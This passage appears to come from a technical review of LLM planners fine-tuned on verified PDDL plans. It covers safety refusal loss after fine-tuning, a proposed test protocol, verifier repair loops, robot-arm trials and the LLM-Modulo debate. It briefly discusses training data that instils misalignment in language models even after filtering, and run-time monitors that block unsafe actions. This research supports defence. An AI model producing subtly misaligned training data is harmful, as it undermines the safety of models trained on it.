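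Hahm and colleagues left the fine-tuned weights alone and put a sentence at the start of each answer, such as a promise to help with constructive tasks and refuse harmful ones. A language model proposed candidate sentences, and an automatic search kept the one that worked best on a few test tasks. The Llama web agent then refused 79% of harmful tasks. The Llama coding agent refused 36%, up from 3%, while its success on household tasks fell from 72% to 69%. Simply starting every answer with "I can't" made the web agent refuse all the harmful tasks but cut the coding agent's household success from 84% to 47%. (The paper gives two different baselines for this agent.)

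A planner's output usually can't contain ordinary sentences, but a guard sentence could still be included as a comment. Hahm and colleagues used a code comment for the web agents' guard sentence, and PDDL also allows comments.

Filtering the training data has had mixed results. *DataShield* (2026) scores harmless examples by how far they shift a model's hidden states toward compliance. Chat models trained on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples were safer than the originals. Plans from one domain are so alike that such a filter might barely distinguish between them.

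*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that training on tool-use examples caused misalignment even after the researchers removed the harmful actions from them. The examples came from a language model instructed to include such actions. VAL also evaluates plans by their actions, so it would not detect a subtler tendency in plans written by another language model. Plans from a symbolic planner should not carry this risk.

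### A test for planning models

The basic test is to give a model the same harmful and harmless requests before and after fine-tuning on accepted plans:

1. Choose a model that often refuses harmful planning requests to begin with. *MADRA* (2025) reports that several prompted household planners rejected fewer than 10% of unsafe instructions, which leaves little room to detect a loss.
2. Write pairs of harmful and harmless requests that need nearly the same actions, in ordinary language and in PDDL. Blocksworld is unsuitable because stacking blocks harms nobody. Add some harmful questions that do not ask for a plan.
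3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on accepted plans and another on the same plans mixed with refusals. Repeat each run with several random seeds, since Cao and colleagues' runs with different seeds differed by up to 26 points in harmful compliance.
4. Give every version the same requests, with a prompt that explicitly allows a refusal. Test the original training prompt separately, because it may forbid one.

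Each answer to a planning request then falls into one of six categories:

| Answer | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Correct refusal | Unnecessary refusal |
| Valid plan | Usable harmful plan | Success |
| Invalid plan or unreadable text | Failed attempt | Planning failure |

As in the tests with safety constraints, failed attempts need their own category. VAL can identify which harmful plans are usable, so this part of the test does not need a language model as a judge.

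Fine-tuning can make a model answer in its training format even when the question calls for an ordinary reply. Some of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' models, trained on multiple-choice questions, answered harmful questions with a single letter, and the judge marked many of these answers as unsafe. A model fine-tuned on plans could similarly answer a question about fraud with "(pick-up a)". Researchers should therefore check that answers are coherent before scoring their safety. The choice of benchmark also matters, since one of the Llama models became safer on one and less safe on another.

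If the model is tested on different harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, each set would need about 290 requests to give an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the refusal rate from 80% to 70%. Using the same requests both times usually reduces this number.

If refusals fall, the second copy will show whether adding refusals to the plans prevents the drop and how many harmless requests the model then rejects. If refusals stay the same but usable harmful plans increase, the model has also become better at planning for harmful goals, and preserving its original refusal rate will not be enough.

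## Trials with a verifier at run time and on robots

Fine-tuned planners still make mistakes. After SFT and GRPO, SLoSa's version of Llama-8B failed on 26% of its test problems. A robot that carried out every plan would often attempt an impossible action or stop short of the goal. A developer can prevent this by having the verifier check each new plan before the robot moves. In published trials, fine-tuned planners still need this check, but it takes much less work because the verifier rejects fewer plans.

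### The repair loop

If the verifier rejects a plan, the model can try again. Xu, Liu and Kong (2026), in *SafePilot*, describe a loop of this kind:

1. A language model turns the user's rules into logical formulas, and a human expert reviews them once for each type of task.
2. The model writes a complete plan.
3. A program checks the plan against the formulas.
4. If the plan fails, the program reports the faulty step and the rule it broke, and the model writes a new plan from the beginning.
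5. The loop ends when a plan passes or the model reaches a set number of attempts. Only an accepted plan goes to the robot.

In one example with six blocks, the model's first plan put block 5 on block 3 while block 2 was still there. The program reported that step 2 broke a precondition. Step 3 was also impossible, but the report covered only the first fault. The model's next plan avoided both mistakes and solved the problem in 12 actions.

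On 50 Blocksworld problems, the models solved noticeably more when the verifier's feedback included an explanation of the fault than when it indicated only that the plan was invalid. PDDL-Instruct's experiments did not settle whether such explanations help, because even their "binary" feedback identified the failed action. Raising the limit from 10 to 20 and then 30 attempts also helped, especially on larger problems.

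Other systems check each action as the model proposes it and keep the ones that pass. Xu, Liu and Kong point out that a series of permitted actions can lead to a state from which the goal can't be reached, such as when a Sokoban box is stuck in a corner. Rewriting the whole plan avoids this problem.

### What an accepted plan guarantees

If the verifier works correctly, the loop never releases a plan that breaks the written specification, however poor the model is. Fine-tuning cannot give this guarantee. After GRPO, SLoSa's Llama-8B wrote 163 executable plans and none broke a safety constraint, but the true violation rate could still be almost 2%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 executable plans with no violations.

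The guarantee holds only for the world as the specification describes it. It is of little use if the rules are wrong or incomplete, and it assumes that every action has the effects the specification lists. *Soteria* (2026), which describes a system for agents that use software tools, acknowledges that its plan check is reliable only if the tools behave as formally described. The system therefore also has a monitor that blocks forbidden actions while the plan runs.

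The loop also does not guarantee that the robot will get a plan. If the model runs out of attempts, SafePilot reports a failure. This is usually safer than carrying out a bad plan, but the task remains undone.

### How much repair adds

Fan and colleagues put SafeGen-LLM's Qwen3-14B into SafePilot, before and after its training with SFT and GRPO. The table shows the share of problems solved:

| Qwen3-14B | Blocksworld | Ferry | Grippers | Spanner | Average |
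|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one attempt | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| Untrained, with repair | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Trained, one attempt | 88% | 96% | 98% | 100% | 95.5% |
| Trained, with repair | 94% | 98% | 98% | 100% | 97.5% |

The untrained model averaged 4.13 "retries" per problem and the trained one 1.16. These figures seem to include the first attempt, because the trained model averaged 1.00 in Spanner, where it solved every problem.

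Fan and colleagues do not state how many problems they used for this test, but the untrained model's 50% scores may come from very few. Two problems per domain could produce its exact averages of 3.50 retries in Blocksworld and 3.00 in Grippers, with one problem solved and the other abandoned after five attempts. The comparison between training and repair does not depend on the number of problems, since the trained model did far better in one attempt than the untrained model did with repair.

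SLoSa's test used Llama-8B on 200 problems, with up to three attempts per problem:

| Llama-8B | Solved on first attempt | Solved after repair | Average attempts | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0% | 0.5% | 2.995 | 5,186 |
| After SFT | 62% | 68% | 1.735 | 2,180 |
| After GRPO | 74% | 77.5% | 1.5 | 1,783 |

Training reduced the average number of tokens by 66%, mostly by halving the number of attempts. The number of tokens per solved problem fell much more. The untrained model used about a million tokens to solve one problem, while the model after GRPO used about 2,300 for each problem it solved.

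Repair does little for a weak model because the verifier can only reject bad plans, and the model still has to produce a good one. If independent attempts each succeed 1% of the time, five attempts give a 5% chance of a valid plan and fifteen give 14%. Feedback helps only if it raises the success rate, which requires the model to interpret the report correctly and choose a correct replacement action. A model that has never learned a domain's rules may fix the reported fault and introduce another. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) adds that some models may never produce the right answer to a problem, in which case extra attempts are useless.

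Repair also added little to SLoSa's trained models because few repair attempts succeeded, about 7% after GRPO and about 8% after SFT. The published averages show that the model after GRPO solved 148 of the 200 problems on the first attempt, 4 on the second and 3 on the third, and never solved the other 45. If its attempts had been independent, it would have solved 98% of the problems in three tries, not 77.5%. The SFT version gained more from repair (6 points against 3.5) mainly because it had more failures left to repair, 76 compared with 52.

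The problems left after the first attempt are the hardest for the model, so a lower success rate is expected. The training may also have contributed, because SLoSa's training prompts contained only the problem and the model never practised using a failure report. Training the model on repairs, as the repair studies did, might help, but nobody has yet tested this inside SafePilot with these models. A third possible cause is greedy decoding, which Xu and colleagues used in their main tests. If they also used it here, a new plan could differ from the old one only because of the feedback in the prompt.

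### Trials on a robot arm

Xu and colleagues then ran Blocksworld tasks on a desktop robot arm, with their SFT and GRPO versions of Qwen3-4B as planners. A model that reads images turned photographs of the blocks and the goal, along with a description of the safety rules, into a PDDL3 file. The planner wrote a plan from that file, and the verifier checked it and sent rejected plans back for revision. The arm carried out only accepted plans, using ready-made movements for each action.

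| Result (30 trials each) | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier accepted no plan | 13 | 11 |
| The verifier accepted a plan, but the arm failed | 4 | 5 |
| The arm completed the task | 13 | 14 |

The difference between the two versions could easily be due to chance. Overall, the arm completed 27 of the 36 accepted plans, or 75% (95% confidence interval 59% to 86%). Of the 60 trials, 24 failed because no plan was accepted and nine because the arm did not complete the plan, so planning was still the bigger obstacle.

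All nine failures after acceptance came from inaccurate placement or limited reach. The verifier could not detect either problem because the PDDL file represents "A on B" as true or false and contains no measurements. A geometric check before execution could catch a stack that is out of reach. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Text2Motion, which combines a language model with a planner that tests whether a sequence of movements is physically feasible. The same work estimates the probability that a whole sequence of learned skills will succeed, which may be better for dealing with inaccurate placement.

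The verifier compares the plan with the PDDL file, not with the table itself, so it may accept a plan for the wrong arrangement if the image model confuses two blocks in the camera image. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation does not cover such errors. The evaluation also used only one workspace and included no comparison with an untrained model or a symbolic planner.

Fan and colleagues tested SafeGen-LLM on a small robot arm, using one Blocksworld problem with a rule about the order of two stacking actions. The model's plan finished the task, while an unsafe sequence made blocks collide. The test confirms that the rule prevented a real collision in that case, but it does not give a success rate. It also provides little evidence about whether the model plans better than a symbolic planner, because the unsafe sequence copied a mistake by a planner using PDDL2, an older version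 of the PDDL planning language that cannot express such rules.

### Memory, power and delay

A robot may have to plan without a connection to a data centre. Xu and colleagues ran their models, stored with 4-bit weights, on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer made for robots:

| Model | Peak memory | Average power | Median time per plan | Energy per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.9 GB | 17.9 W | 18.3 s | 316 J |
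| Llama-8B | 6.1 GB | 23.1 W | 15.9 s | 355 J |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.5 GB | 26.4 W | 22.0 s | 581 J |

This Jetson has 64 GB of memory, which was enough. The energy use is modest, since 316 joules would run a 10-watt lamp for about half a minute. An RTX 4080 desktop graphics card wrote a plan in 6 to 8 seconds but used 45% to 70% more energy per plan.

Delay is the main drawback. If a repair takes as long as a first attempt, Llama-8B would need about 24 seconds per problem after GRPO, compared with 48 seconds before training, when it would almost always fail to produce a valid plan. Such delays are acceptable for a robot about to tidy a room, but too long for one that has to react to a person stepping in front of it.

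Neither study tested a symbolic planner on the robot, although a planner could directly use the PDDL file that the verifier already needs. SafeGen-LLM's Blocksworld problems have only three to six blocks, so a planner would probably solve most of them in less time than the language model needs. But on 41 larger Blocksworld problems, with 10 to 50 blocks, Fast Downward and OPTIC often reached Xu and colleagues' limit of 300 seconds, while GPT-5.6 Sol's running time stayed fairly stable. GPT-5.6 Sol is a large model that does not run on the robot, however, so this result does not show that a small fine-tuned model could solve the problems on which the planners fail.

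### Should the verifier stay outside the model?

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for keeping a separate verifier. In its framework, language models propose plans, and sound verifiers, which never accept an invalid plan, decide which to use. "Hard" critics such as VAL check correctness, while "soft" critics, which can be language models, judge matters such as style. People help write the action rules once per domain and clarify each problem, but they do not guide the model's attempts, because a person who knows the answer can give it away without noticing.

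In this arrangement, *soundness* (every plan the system returns is valid) depends on the verifiers, while *completeness* (the system finds a plan whenever one exists) depends on the model. In early tests with up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, the system solved 82% of Blocksworld problems, but only about 10% when misleading names replaced the usual ones. Every plan it returned was valid in both cases.

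Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, tested the framework on scheduling tasks with up to ten attempts. These are GPT-4o's results:

| Task | One attempt | With critics |
|---|---|---|
| Travel itineraries with a budget and preferences | 8.3% | 23.9% |
| Trips through several cities | 3.4% | 40.0% |
| Meetings with friends around a city | 49.1% | 59.8% |
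| Shared calendars | 56.1% | 83.3% |

The critics were the benchmarks' own grading programs, so any answer they accepted was correct by definition. Even with these critics, GPT-4o found no acceptable itinerary for three-quarters of the travel requests. The smaller GPT-4o-mini solved none of the 200 hardest trips, with or without the critics.

Researchers who train the verifier's knowledge into the model reply that a repair loop doesn't change the model, so the model repeats the same kinds of mistake on every new problem. Xu and colleagues say this wastes tokens, time and computation. Belcamino and colleagues observe that most systems use VAL to filter or repair plans and rarely as a direct training signal. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) takes training further by teaching one model to write, judge and edit PDDL from a symbolic solver's feedback.

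The 2024 position held that language models cannot plan by themselves and that fine-tuning has no major effect. The first claim is out of date, and so is the second, at least within the training domains. The case for an external verifier does not depend on either claim, because a model that is right 95% of the time still makes errors that something has to catch.

The two sides' positions also overlap. In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues recommended using accepted plans as fine-tuning data. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), by members of the same group, described training on verified answers as "compiling the signal from the verifier into the model parameters". On the other side, Xu and colleagues kept the verifier in place for their robot trials. Training reduces the number of plans the verifier rejects, and the verifier stops the bad ones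 that remain, so a developer who can check plans at run time has good reason to use both.

A robot that receives a request in ordinary language, with no formal specification, is a harder case. Fine-tuning is most attractive here, but the verifier's guarantee is available only if someone first translates the request into PDDL or logic and checks the translation.

Newer systems try to make run-time checking more efficient. *GAVEL* (2026) describes a program that simulates each action and repairs simple faults itself, calling the language model only when a repair requires understanding the task. In its tests, such checks remained useful as language models improved. In *interwhen*, Bhat, Chanda and colleagues propose monitors that check an answer at run time instead of waiting until it is finished.

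### Use outside the laboratory

As of December 2026, no developer appears to have published a field trial of a planner fine-tuned on verified plans. In the closest case, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 metres on Mars on December 8, 2025, and 246 metres on December 10, along routes planned by a language model. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, engineers used Claude, the company's general-purpose model, to write the commands.

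A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach the rover, so the engineers could not correct a bad command in time. Before sending the commands, they tested them on a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. This simulation tests much more of the physical machine than a PDDL verifier does, and a similar one for a robot arm could catch a stack that is too high. The drives support checking plans before execution, but they are not evidence about fine-tuning, since nothing suggests that Claude had trained on verified rover plans.
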